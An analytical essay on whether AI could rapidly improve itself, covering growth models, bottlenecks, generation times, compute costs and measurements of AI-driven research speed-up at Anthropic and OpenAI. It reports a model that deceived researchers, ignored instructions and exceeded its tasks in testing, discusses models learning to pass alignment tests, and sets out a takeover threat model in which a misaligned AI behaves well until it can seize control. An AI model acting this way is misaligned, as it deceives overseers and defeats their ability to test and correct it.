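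Thorstad cites world population growth as a warning from history. In 1960, a well-known model fitted to past growth predicted an infinite population by 2026. The model fit well for a time, but then birth rates fell.

Ord's account of such models offers a good reply, that a model of explosive growth can be useful without holding forever. If it held for ten doublings, AI software would become a thousand times as efficient before growth slowed. Thorstad's argument is therefore much stronger against predictions of godlike machines than against predictions of a few years of unusually fast progress.

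The AI researcher François Chollet made a different objection in his 2017 essay *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*. He argued that intelligence can't be increased by changing the brain alone, because it develops in a particular body and environment, and most of what people can do depends on tools, books and institutions built up over thousands of years. No single human has designed a mind greater than their own, so he saw no reason to expect a single machine to do it.

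This objection works well against Good's original argument, which compared one machine with one person. It is weaker against L = CA, which describes a population of AI researchers who can use the same libraries, code and computers as their human colleagues.

Chollet also pointed out that science already improves itself, since discoveries produce better instruments and methods, yet its progress has been roughly linear while its resources have grown exponentially. Thorstad reports that exponential growth in computing power has likewise brought only linear gains in chess, Go, weather forecasting and protein folding.

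Whether progress looks linear depends on the unit, however. Chess players measure strength in Elo points, and in the Stockfish data each doubling of efficiency adds about 99 points. If efficiency doubles every year, it grows exponentially, while the program's Elo rating rises by a steady 99 points a year. The growth equation needs only the gain in efficiency, because efficiency determines how many AI researchers a computer can run. The linear pattern is a better argument against the claim that each researcher would also become rapidly more intelligent.

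The objection about bottlenecks is harder to answer. Thorstad notes that if nine tenths of a process becomes instant and the last tenth doesn't change, the whole process gets only ten times faster. Cunningham and colleagues expect something similar within AI software, where AI may improve some algorithms much more than others. A program that already gets half the physically possible performance out of a chip can at most double its speed. Such uneven improvement would produce a spurt of growth that ends when the unimproved parts account for most of the cost.

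They also describe a METR experiment with results consistent with this. Agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model, a task on which people had already made a lot of progress. At first the agents found improvements more cheaply than people, whose labour costs about $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed. But after spending a few thousand dollars, the agents had nearly stopped improving the program. They may have used up the easy ideas within their ability. A more capable agent could find more, so the result is better evidence about running one agent for longer than about replacing it with a better one.

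Bottlenecks don't have to be permanent either. Once one part of the work limits the rest, researchers have a strong reason to automate it. The World Commerce Review article finds that bottlenecks dampen growth, but that AI can offset this if it takes over new tasks quickly enough.

In *Lossy self-improvement*, Nathan Lambert's reason for doubting a fast takeoff is friction in the process. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* has a term that expresses this well. Its reproduction number is

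χa / σ

where a is the boost that a better AI system could give to further research, χ is the fraction of it that survives testing, integration and training to reach the next system, and σ is the rate at which research gets harder (not the elasticity of substitution). If a is three times σ, the loop can lose half of every gain and still have a reproduction number of 1.5. If a is only 1.5 times σ, the same loss brings it down to 0.75 and the effect dies away.

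Friction therefore slows self-improvement but doesn't necessarily stop it from accelerating. Lambert may well be right about the outcome, but the argument holds only if χ is small enough, and nobody has measured χ, a or this σ. The losses could also shrink if AI gets better at testing and integrating its own work.

### More efficient or more intelligent

Even if r were well above 1, the growth equation would predict an explosion of efficiency, not intelligence. A thousandfold increase in A means that a computer can run a thousand AI researchers where it used to run one. Ord calls this a "labour explosion" and points out that there is still no good model of an intelligence explosion.

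Ord treats the labour explosion as something like a lower limit, because AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent, and presumably would when that was the better use of their time. This inference is reasonable if intelligence can be improved in the same way as efficiency, but the estimates of r come from efficiency data, so they can't confirm that it can. A thousand average researchers might never have an idea that one exceptional researcher would have.

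The word "efficiency" also has more than one meaning. Whitfill and Wu mean the computation needed to run an AI researcher, whereas Cunningham and colleagues mean the computation needed to train a model to a given level. A technique that reduces the computation needed to run a finished model immediately multiplies the number of AI researchers, but it may not make the next model more capable.

Cunningham and colleagues also separate the abilities that help with AI research from those that matter in the rest of the economy. AI could rapidly get better at optimising code, where a computer can check the result in minutes, while improving slowly at work that depends on scarce data or judgement. The software loop can accelerate with only the first kind of ability, but human-level AI needs both. A self-improving system could therefore pass the threshold for acceleration and still be a poor manager,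 nurse or teacher for years.

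## How long each attempt takes and what it costs

An improvement in AI research helps with the next one only after somebody has built it, tested it and put it to work. The time this takes limits how fast a system can improve itself, even if ideas never get harder to find. The economists' growth equation leaves out this delay because it treats research as a continuous process in which every improvement helps immediately.

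### The slowest step

Suppose an AI company needs 100 days to get from one model to a slightly better one. People spend 80 of those days writing code, fixing it and deciding what to try, and computers spend the other 20 training the model. If AI makes the people's part ten times faster, the 80 days become 8 and the whole cycle takes 28 days, which is about 3.6 times faster. Even if the people's part took no time, training would still take 20 days, so speeding up the people's part alone can make the cycle at most five times faster.

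Computer engineers know this rule as Amdahl's law:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

where p is the share of the original time that gets faster and s is how many times faster it gets. Here p is 0.8 and s is 10.

The law also shows where further effort should go. Once the cycle takes 28 days, making people's work another ten times faster would save about 7 days, but doubling training speed would save 10. Kelly's objection to "thinkism" describes the extreme case, in which thinking takes no time and experiments take as long as ever. Autoresearch is already close to that, because it spends nearly all its time on five-minute training runs.

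But the limit of five applies to the number of cycles, and a better researcher might get more out of each one. If AI chose changes so well that every 28-day cycle brought twice the improvement, progress would be about seven times as fast as before. A good researcher might also shorten the slow step, for instance by testing an idea on a smaller model.

### From seconds to decades

The many loops in AI development run at very different speeds. Ord's examples range from seconds, for redesigning the code around a model, to decades, for replacing extreme ultraviolet lithography, the method that prints the finest patterns on today's chips. Training a leading model falls in between. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the final training run of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took 90 to 165 days on 40,000 to 100,000 chips.

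| What changes | Time for one attempt | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code around a model | Seconds to hours | About two hours per rewrite in AIDE² |
| Training code of a small model | Minutes | Five minutes in autoresearch |
| Later stages of a model's training | Days to weeks | Four rounds in several weeks in A-Evolve-Training |
| A leading model, trained from the beginning | Months | 90 to 165 days for GPT-4.5's final run |
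| A chip or a chip factory | Years | Design, testing and the start of production |
| The technology for making chips | Decades | A successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography |

Each of the quick loops changes only a small part of the system, which may make them a less likely route to an intelligence explosion than their speed suggests. Ord expects an agent that keeps redesigning its own harness to run out of improvements quickly if the model inside stays the same. The experiments so far mostly support this. Mike Perry's 1984 program and METR's agents both soon found few or no further improvements. A company can run a quick loop thousands of times while it trains its next large model, but once the easy gains are gone it has to wait for that model.

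Failed attempts also lengthen the generation time, which is the time it takes to get from one AI system to the improved system that continues the work. AIDE² kept only one proposal in fourteen, so a new version of its inner agent arrived about every 27 hours.

Running attempts in parallel can save much of that time. If AIDE² had tested 14 proposals at once, each with a one-in-fourteen chance of success, at least one would have succeeded 65% of the time, and the average wait would have fallen to about three hours. It would have needed about 22 attempts per success instead of 14, because some batches would contain more than one successful proposal. It also couldn't have used one proposal's failure to improve the others in the same batch. A company with enough computers can therefore spend more money to shorten the wait, but not below the length of one attempt.

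### Ord's theorem

The most extreme forecasts of self-improvement assume that each round takes less time than the last. Ord discusses an example that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. In it, AI systems take over the work of making computers faster, and they run on the computers they improve. Every time the computers double in speed, so do the AI systems, and the next doubling takes half as long. If the first takes 12 months, the second takes 6, the third takes 3, and so on, and infinitely many doublings take 24 months in total.

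In August 2026 Ord worked out exactly when this can happen. Call the generation times T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on, and let A be the system's ability. A becomes infinite by some finite date if, and only if, both of these conditions hold:

1. The sum T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … is finite.
2. A passes every possible level if the cycles continue for long enough.

The proof has two cases. If the sum is infinite, only finitely many cycles can finish before any given date, and each adds a finite amount to A, so A is still finite on that date. If the sum is finite, infinitely many cycles finish by a fixed date, and by the second condition A exceeds every level by then.

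Even if cycle times shrink towards zero, their total can grow without limit. If cycle n takes 12/n months, the first five cycles last 12, 6, 4, 3 and 2.4 months. The total time is 12 times the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ..., which also counts records in blind search and has no limit. A hundred cycles take about five years and ten thousand take nearly ten. If cycle n takes 12/n² months instead, all the cycles finish within 20 months.

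The size of each gain matters surprisingly little in the theorem. Suppose every cycle takes a year and adds the square of the current ability. Starting from 1, A rises to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million after five years, but it is still finite at every date. If the same rule applied continuously, as in the growth equation, A would be infinite after one year. But if the generation times shrink fast enough, A becomes infinite in a finite time even if each cycle adds just 1.

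A minimum cycle time rules out infinite growth in a finite time. Suppose no cycle can take less than a month. The first four cycles in Solomonoff's example take 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months as before, but every later one takes a full month. By month 24 the system has completed five cycles instead of infinitely many.

Ord thinks there is very likely a minimum time for each generation, because each kind of improvement takes a certain amount of time to make, however good the researchers are. That minimum may be much shorter than today's generation times. Companies can shorten a training run by making it smaller. OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final training run than for GPT-4.5's, and Epoch AI suggests that, under pressure from competitors, it didn't want to wait for a larger run. But a smaller run usually produces a smaller gain. If better software makes training four times as efficient, a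 company can train an equally good model in a quarter of the time or a better one in the same time, but it can't get the full benefit of both.

Since Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects infinite ability, the theorem is mainly useful for showing what to measure. A measure of ability could grow by 10% one month, 20% the next, 30% the month after and so on forever without becoming infinite, so accelerating growth alone doesn't show that an explosion has no natural limit. Forecasters also need to know how far the generation time can fall, and Ord suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report their generation times. This is sensible, but he admits that some loops have no clear generations. Researchers may start using part of an improvement long before the next model is finished, so two companies working at the same speed could report different numbers.

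### Fast growth with a minimum cycle time

Once generation times have reached their minimum, growth depends on how much each generation adds to ability. A fixed amount gives linear growth, and a fixed percentage gives exponential growth. With one generation a month, a gain of 10% per generation multiplies ability by about 3 in a year, and a gain of 50% multiplies it by about 130.

Ord considers the fixed percentage quite plausible, and combines it with an upper limit on ability to describe an explosion in four phases, numbered from zero:

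- Phase 0: people do all the research, and ability grows exponentially at a human pace.
- Phase 1: AI takes over more of the work and the generation time falls, so the growth rate itself rises. This is the only phase in which growth is faster than exponential.
- Phase 2: AI does all the research and the generation time stops falling. Growth is exponential again, but much faster than in phase 0.
- Phase 3: ability approaches its upper limit and levels off.

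Suppose each cycle adds 10%, and automation gradually cuts the cycle from a year to a month. Growth rises from 10% a year to more than 200% a year and then stays there. Someone who measured growth only while the cycle was getting shorter could easily conclude that it would keep accelerating without limit.

The phases are a plausible story rather than a forecast fitted to data. The upper limit on ability might come from the chips, the type of algorithm, gaps in the training data or weaknesses in the AI that started the process. If the limit is low enough, ability will level off before the generation time reaches its minimum, and phase 2 will never happen.

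Ord does not present this as reassuring. If AI made research ten times faster and the pace never rose again, the world would still get a decade's worth of progress every year. Companies, governments and safety researchers would have a tenth of the usual time to respond to each advance.

Even this would be hard to achieve under Amdahl's law. In the 100-day example, the 20 days of training alone would prevent it, unless AI also shortened the training or made each cycle more productive.

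### What the computing costs

Attempts differ even more in cost than in duration. Epoch AI assumes that renting one of the chips used for GPT-4.5 cost between $1.50 and $3 an hour. At those prices, a five-minute attempt in autoresearch costs between 13 and 25 cents, and Karpathy's 700 experiments would have cost at most about $175, plus the agent's fees. Multiplying the lowest estimates of chips, days and price for GPT-4.5's final run gives $130 million, and multiplying the highest gives $1.2 billion. Because a company can afford many failed small experiments, it tries to settle as much as possible with them before the large run.

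According to Epoch AI, OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and another $1.8 billion on running models for users. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that the final training runs of OpenAI's released models made up 9.6% of the $5 billion, or about $480 million.

The other 90% paid for experiments at various sizes, basic research, artificial training data, and models that OpenAI never released. Many of the experiments succeeded, in the sense that their results went into the final models, so not all of the 90% went on failures. Nobody outside the company knows what share of the money paid for ideas that OpenAI dropped.

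The estimate is rough, but the conclusion doesn't depend on the details. It comes from press reports about investor documents, which included projections for the last months of the year. The documents listed $1 billion as the research part of the bill but spread the cost over "multiple years", and Epoch AI assumed two. Final runs would account for 12% of the total if the right number were one year, and 8% if it were three. These are shares of spending. The experiments' share of the calculations is probably smaller, because chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run.

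Denain and Wu found a similar pattern at two much smaller Chinese companies, using documents from their stock market listings. Final runs took 22.6% of research computing at MiniMax, which spent $141 million over a year, and 12.3% at Z.ai, which spent $216 million.

A company that follows the leaders should need fewer experiments, because it can learn from their successes and failures. MiniMax's higher share fits this idea, but Z.ai's share doesn't. MiniMax's share also falls to about 12% without its video models, although that figure is probably too low. Three companies are too few to show how much a follower saves.

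More recent figures mostly cover research computing as a whole. OpenAI expected to spend about $9 billion on it in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training its models that year and about $2.7 billion on serving customers. Anthropic's total computing bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion, most of it for research and less than a third for serving customers (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*).

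Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that AI companies report how they divide their computing power, and the company has begun to publish its own figures. In one week of July 2026, AI-driven research used about 12% of Anthropic's research computing and safety work used about 6%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). One week may not be typical, but regular figures would show whether AI-driven research was taking a growing share.

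New ideas for training models also take more and more computing to develop. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates the computing used to develop 36 innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models. Among the innovations that needed a lot of computing, the amount doubled every year. The list includes only ideas that worked, so the estimates leave out the computing spent on ideas that didn't.

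So far, budgets have grown faster than the cost of an expensive attempt. Josh You compares Anthropic's fourfold yearly growth with threefold growth at OpenAI in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. If a company triples its spending each year while the cost of an expensive attempt doubles, it can make 1.5 times as many such attempts as the year before, and more if computing gets cheaper. But spending can't triple forever. If it levelled off while the cost kept doubling, the number of expensive attempts would halve every year. How much that would slow research depends on whether extra thinking can replace experiments, which the economic evidence doesn't settle.

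### Failures that developers can't simply repeat

An AI company can drop a five-minute experiment and start another straight away, but it loses much more when it drops a finished model. A finished model can fail even if it is more capable than the one before. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its new model GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). OpenAI had planned to launch it in October.

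*OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), which summarises a report in The Wall Street Journal, attributes the cancellation to problems with alignment, meaning whether an AI system does what its developers intend. OpenAI had expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially in handling tasks without human help. In internal tests, however, the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and took actions beyond its assigned tasks. These faults are worse in a model that works alone, because nobody is watching each step.

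This failure was expensive, but OpenAI could recover from it. The problem showed up in tests before customers used the model, and the company released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

When developers use test results to adjust a rejected model and try again, they can partly teach it to pass the tests instead of fixing the fault. The formula for filtering training data can illustrate the effect with invented numbers. Suppose that 30% of new models are seriously misaligned, and that the tests catch 90% of those and never reject a good model. About 4% of the models that pass will then be misaligned. If the adjustments mean that the tests catch only half of the misaligned models, the figure rises to about 18%. Developers therefore need to find out what went wrong, and to keep some tests that they never use for making adjustments.

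Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that developers will eventually face an alignment failure they can't recover from. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he wrote that they must get alignment right on the "first critical try". The argument goes roughly like this:

1. At some level of ability, an AI system could kill everyone or take permanent control if it wanted to.
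2. If the first system to operate at that level is badly misaligned, nobody will be left in a position to correct the mistake.
3. Developers can test only weaker systems, or systems they have contained, and neither is in a position to succeed at a takeover.
4. Good behaviour in those tests may not continue once a takeover would succeed, because a misaligned system might behave well until then.
5. So the methods have to work the first time in a situation where nobody has been able to test them.

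Yudkowsky doesn't think alignment is impossible in principle. He thinks people can't solve it in the usual way, by failing and trying again.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He agreed that some failures may be impossible to undo, but argued that researchers can still learn beforehand. Weaker systems already deceive people and exploit flaws in their tests, so researchers can study these faults and try remedies while mistakes are still survivable. GPT-6.1 Astra is a good example of this kind of practice. The atomic bomb's designers got similar practice from testing its parts.

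Christiano's distinction is correct, and it makes the argument less hopeless than it first sounds, but it doesn't show that the practice will be good enough. The bomb's designers had a theory they could use to predict how the parts would behave together, and alignment researchers have nothing as reliable. Practice on small versions can also mislead, as it misled Langley. The disagreement is about whether the faults of weaker systems resemble those of dangerous ones. Step 4 is the hardest to settle by experiment, because both sides would expect a system to behave well in every test, for different reasons.

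There may also be no single critical moment. How dangerous a system is depends on its ability, what people let it control, and how well they defend themselves. If access and ability both grow slowly, a misaligned system might cause a serious but limited accident before any system can cause a catastrophe. Yudkowsky would answer that a capable enough system would avoid revealing itself this way. This is plausible for a system that plans well, but a weaker one may try to take control too early and fail.

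The speed of self-improvement affects how much practice people get. Suppose AI has to become 10,000 times as capable, on some measure, to go from clearly harmless to able to defeat its developers. If each generation doubles capability, developers can study 13 models on the way, but they can study only three if each generation multiplies it by ten. For this reason, Ord lists larger jumps between models among the dangers of recursive self-improvement.

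Researchers would have more than a decade to understand the failures if thirteen generations of models came out yearly, but about a year if they came out monthly. SpaceX launched again eight weeks after its third Falcon 1 failure, which was quick for a rocket company. An AI company on monthly cycles that took eight weeks to fix a fault would fall almost two generations behind a competitor that didn't stop.

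## How much AI has sped up AI research

AI companies say AI already makes their researchers several times faster. Much of their evidence comes from asking the researchers, but an experiment found that people can be wrong even about whether AI makes them faster or slower.

### Programmers who thought they were faster

In early 2025 METR recruited 16 experienced programmers who worked on large open-source projects. They supplied 246 real tasks from those projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards the programmers still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

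These figures describe AI tools from early 2025, used by people who already knew their projects extremely well. The choice of tasks may also have affected the results. The participant who wrote *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* kept important or daunting tasks out of the study to avoid possibly having to do them without AI. The participant also left out large open-ended tasks, on which AI might have helped more, and thought it would be a mistake to still cite the result three months later.

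METR then ran a second trial with newer tools and reported in February that AI now probably speeds programmers up (METR, 2026). Programmers from the first trial needed about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits about 4% less, but neither result was precise enough to rule out no effect. The method had also become unreliable, because some programmers refused to take part if it meant working without AI, and others withheld the tasks they most wanted to use it for. For example, AI might halve the time for half of someone's tasks and make no difference to the rest. If that person withholds the tasks that AI speeds up, the experiment will find no effect.

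The 19% slowdown is therefore out of date, but the gap between the programmers' own estimates and METR's measurements is still a good reason to distrust surveys.

### What the companies report

In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026 the typical engineer there merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The company says the eightfold figure is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code and ignores their quality.

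The fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported is the median answer from a March 2026 poll of 130 people on its research teams. They compared their output using Mythos Preview with what they would have produced without any AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower, partly because of METR's research on such estimates. METR (2026) had already reviewed an earlier Anthropic staff survey about its models' abilities and found that it provided little evidence. The sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one.

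AI can also increase the amount of work done by more than it increases the value of that work. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that greatly reduced one class of errors, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. The fixes were useful, but no one would have spent four years on them, because they were worth less to the company than four years of an engineer's most important work.

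Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to infer productivity from the code figures. Suppose engineers used to spend half their time writing code, and every project needs code and other work in fixed proportions. Even if AI made coding instant, they could finish only twice as many projects and so merge only twice as much code. An eightfold rise in merged code suggests that the other work got faster too, and Kwa infers that AI has plausibly more than doubled what researchers achieve. Others at METR disagree. His estimate could be too high, because people may write far more code for each useful result once writing it takes almost no effort.

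OpenAI has published similar figures. In September, its *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". OpenAI defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI also warned that overall progress probably won't rise as fast as its measures of researchers' activity.

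By one of those measures, AI agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for each day worked by a person in the research organisation. Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day*, notes that this counts running time, not discoveries or successful experiments. Three agents that spend eight hours each on a bad idea add three workdays to the total.

In November, OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (2026) gave more detail on which tasks its agents do well and badly. According to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), the agents completed 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but only about a quarter of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models).

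An agent with a 46% success rate can save less than 46% of a person's time, because the person has to check its work. Suppose a task takes a person three hours, checking the agent's answer takes half an hour, and the person has to start again whenever the agent fails. The agent saves an average of 83 minutes per task, but checking takes 30, so the net saving is 53 minutes, or 29% of the three hours.

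*Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026), on LessWrong, notes that in the same OpenAI data, researchers' use of coding tools had risen about 900% since July, and lines of code per contributor had also grown steeply. But the number of experiments per researcher, which is close to a count of attempts, had almost levelled off. A shortage of computing power could explain this, since agents can write the code for an experiment but can't supply the chips to run it. The experiments may also have become larger or better chosen, which a count wouldn't show.

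### METR's assessment of Anthropic

A more direct approach is to measure how fast the models themselves improve. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough outside attempt. Anthropic invited METR to examine its internal data. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and doesn't accept payment for such work, though AI companies give it free use of their models.

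Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises METR's work at Anthropic. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks there between August and October. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. They saw scores for unreleased models but didn't try the models.

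The main measurement was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. An index of this kind gives each model an ability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and chooses the values that best fit the formula

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where a describes how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The formula puts results from easy and hard benchmarks on one scale, so it can compare models that took different tests.

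The measure becomes less reliable when models have nearly solved the benchmarks. A rise from 96% to 98% adds about nine times as much to measured ability as a rise from 50% to 52%, so a few lucky answers or faulty questions can make a large difference. This affects Anthropic's models, which are getting close to the top of more and more of its benchmarks.

METR found that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025. The 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, but Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. With other reasonable choices, such as a different assumption about how task difficulty varies, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9. Most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

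The estimate also fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports METR's two possible explanations, that Anthropic's earlier figures were understated or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. The team said that a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't be surprising.

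The cause of the acceleration is harder to establish than its size. METR was confident that training compute hadn't grown faster than before, which rules out the simplest alternative to AI as the cause. It thought other factors probably contributed a lot in late 2025, but guessed from data and interviews that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. If the pace doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old pace. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and that AI had led them to try far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause.

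METR also found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that it might soon.

Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. The removed material included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic also dropped a planned check on how it divides computing power between safety and capabilities before METR had reached a conclusion. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work.

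These are serious limits, since the published range includes almost no acceleration and readers can't see why METR favours a figure near 2. But METR doesn't seem to have set out to find this result. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher outside METR, had expected AI to speed up progress in 2026 by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3.

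### From doubled progress to tenfold researchers

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than that. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, puts the figure at very roughly tenfold. She now works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Her argument has four steps, each with an assumption of its own:

1. The growth in a model's capabilities comes from training compute and from better algorithms. She assumes that compute kept growing at its old rate, so the extra progress came from algorithms.
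2. Algorithms must therefore have improved more than twice as fast as before. If compute and algorithms used to contribute one unit of progress each, doubling the total to four requires three units from algorithms. If algorithms used to contribute two units out of three, they must now contribute five out of six, which is 2.5 times as much. Cotra's own range is about 2.5 to 3, but she widens it to between 2 and 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain.
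3. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. She assumes that the two are equally important and that progress is proportional to √(labour × experiment compute). If experiment compute isn't growing any faster, doubling progress in algorithms takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times.
4. Ideas get harder to find, and faster progress uses up the easy ones sooner. After several months at the higher pace, researchers would need even more help to maintain it, perhaps tenfold.

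By tenfold, Cotra means that each researcher gets ten days of work done in one day. This is more than a team of ten would achieve, because team members have to coordinate. Anthropic's staff gave a similar figure, about twelvefold, in informal Slack polls where they voted with emoji. Cotra finds the agreement striking, but METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and its first programming trial suggests that this caution is justified.

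The result is sensitive to the starting estimate. If progress rose by a factor of 1.4 instead of 2, the same calculation gives about a threefold gain in labour before the last step.

Step 3 is also uncertain, because economists don't know how easily labour can replace experiments. The square root corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of 1. With an elasticity of 2, making algorithms improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast would take about five or six times the labour, instead of six to nine. With an elasticity of 0.5, no amount of extra labour would be enough, and the gain would need another explanation, such as AI that makes each experiment more informative.

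### Anthropic's threshold

Whether the pace of progress has doubled also matters for Anthropic's safety policy, which sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration by AI. As Cotra summarises it, the company must observe capabilities advancing, or expect them to advance, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI must plausibly be the cause.

In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly but had not yet doubled its pace. According to Brinsa, the company was less definite in a private version of that report, where it gave a central estimate just below a factor of 2 and called a higher figure plausible. METR used one of the company's leading indicators to calculate a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed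 little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, so it also had to tell investors about its risks. In early November it wrote in its filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and in an amended filing on 10 November it said it had met it. The company said it based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

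The policy counts an expected acceleration as well as an observed one, so Anthropic was following its own rule. But the statement doesn't independently confirm METR's estimate, which describes progress that has already happened. METR also compared recent progress with the average over 19 months, whereas the policy uses the fastest sustained rate as its baseline. Suppose the average had been 15 points a year, the fastest sustained rate 18, and the new rate 30. The new rate would be twice the baseline by METR's method but only about 1.7 times the baseline by the policy's.

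### A one-time speed-up or a compounding one

For recursive self-improvement, it matters more whether the pace will keep rising than whether it has already doubled. AI could bring a single burst of progress, a pace that is faster but constant, or a pace that keeps rising because each model does more to speed up the next. The recent trend in AECI is about 29 points a year, which suggests an earlier pace of about 15. Starting from there, the possibilities look like this:

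| | Points gained after one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old pace throughout | 15 | 30 | 45 |
| One jump of 15 points, then the old pace | 30 | 45 | 60 |
| Pace doubles once and stays there | 30 | 60 | 90 |
| Pace doubles every year | 30 | 90 | 210 |

The last three rows are identical after one year, which is how long the acceleration in METR's data had lasted, but the timing of gains within the year helps somewhat to tell them apart. Mowshowitz accepts that one could argue for a single jump with the first Mythos model by looking only at public models, but the newer internal models make that much harder to believe. A commenter in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that a jump combined with a smaller lasting rise in slope, to 1.63 times its earlier value, also fits quite well.

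The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist proposed a different cause for the lasting rise in a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), written after METR's report. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, around the time it introduced reasoning models, which learn through reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Anthropic's models didn't begin improving faster until late 2025, when their rate rose by a similar amount. Perhaps Anthropic got the same benefit from reasoning models later. If AI assistance had caused a second acceleration across the industry, the leading models should now be improving four times as fast as before 2024, but they are not improving that quickly.

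This is a good objection because it explains the size of the change as well as its timing, and no one thinks coding agents caused OpenAI's acceleration in 2024. METR allows for causes other than AI in late 2025. The evidence that Anthropic removed includes METR's reasons for thinking that AI had become the main cause by October 2026, so outsiders can't tell how well those reasons answer the objection.

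OpenAI's data from 2026 don't settle the question either. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined how well 13 of the company's models predict code from its own codebase. They used each model's loss after the first stage of training, before reinforcement learning. Loss is lower when a model gives the correct next piece of text a higher probability. Until early 2026 the loss fell by about 0.022 a year, and since then it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. If the loss is measured in natural logarithms, the typical probability of the correct piece used to rise by about 2% a year and now rises by about 17%.

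A post in *gw's Shortform* (2026) argues that OpenAI was mostly catching up. The company had struggled for two years to scale up the first stage of training, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The author calls this explanation "the null hypothesis to beat", and it fits the timing well. A backlog of human ideas would produce one large improvement, whereas AI assistance should produce continuing improvement.

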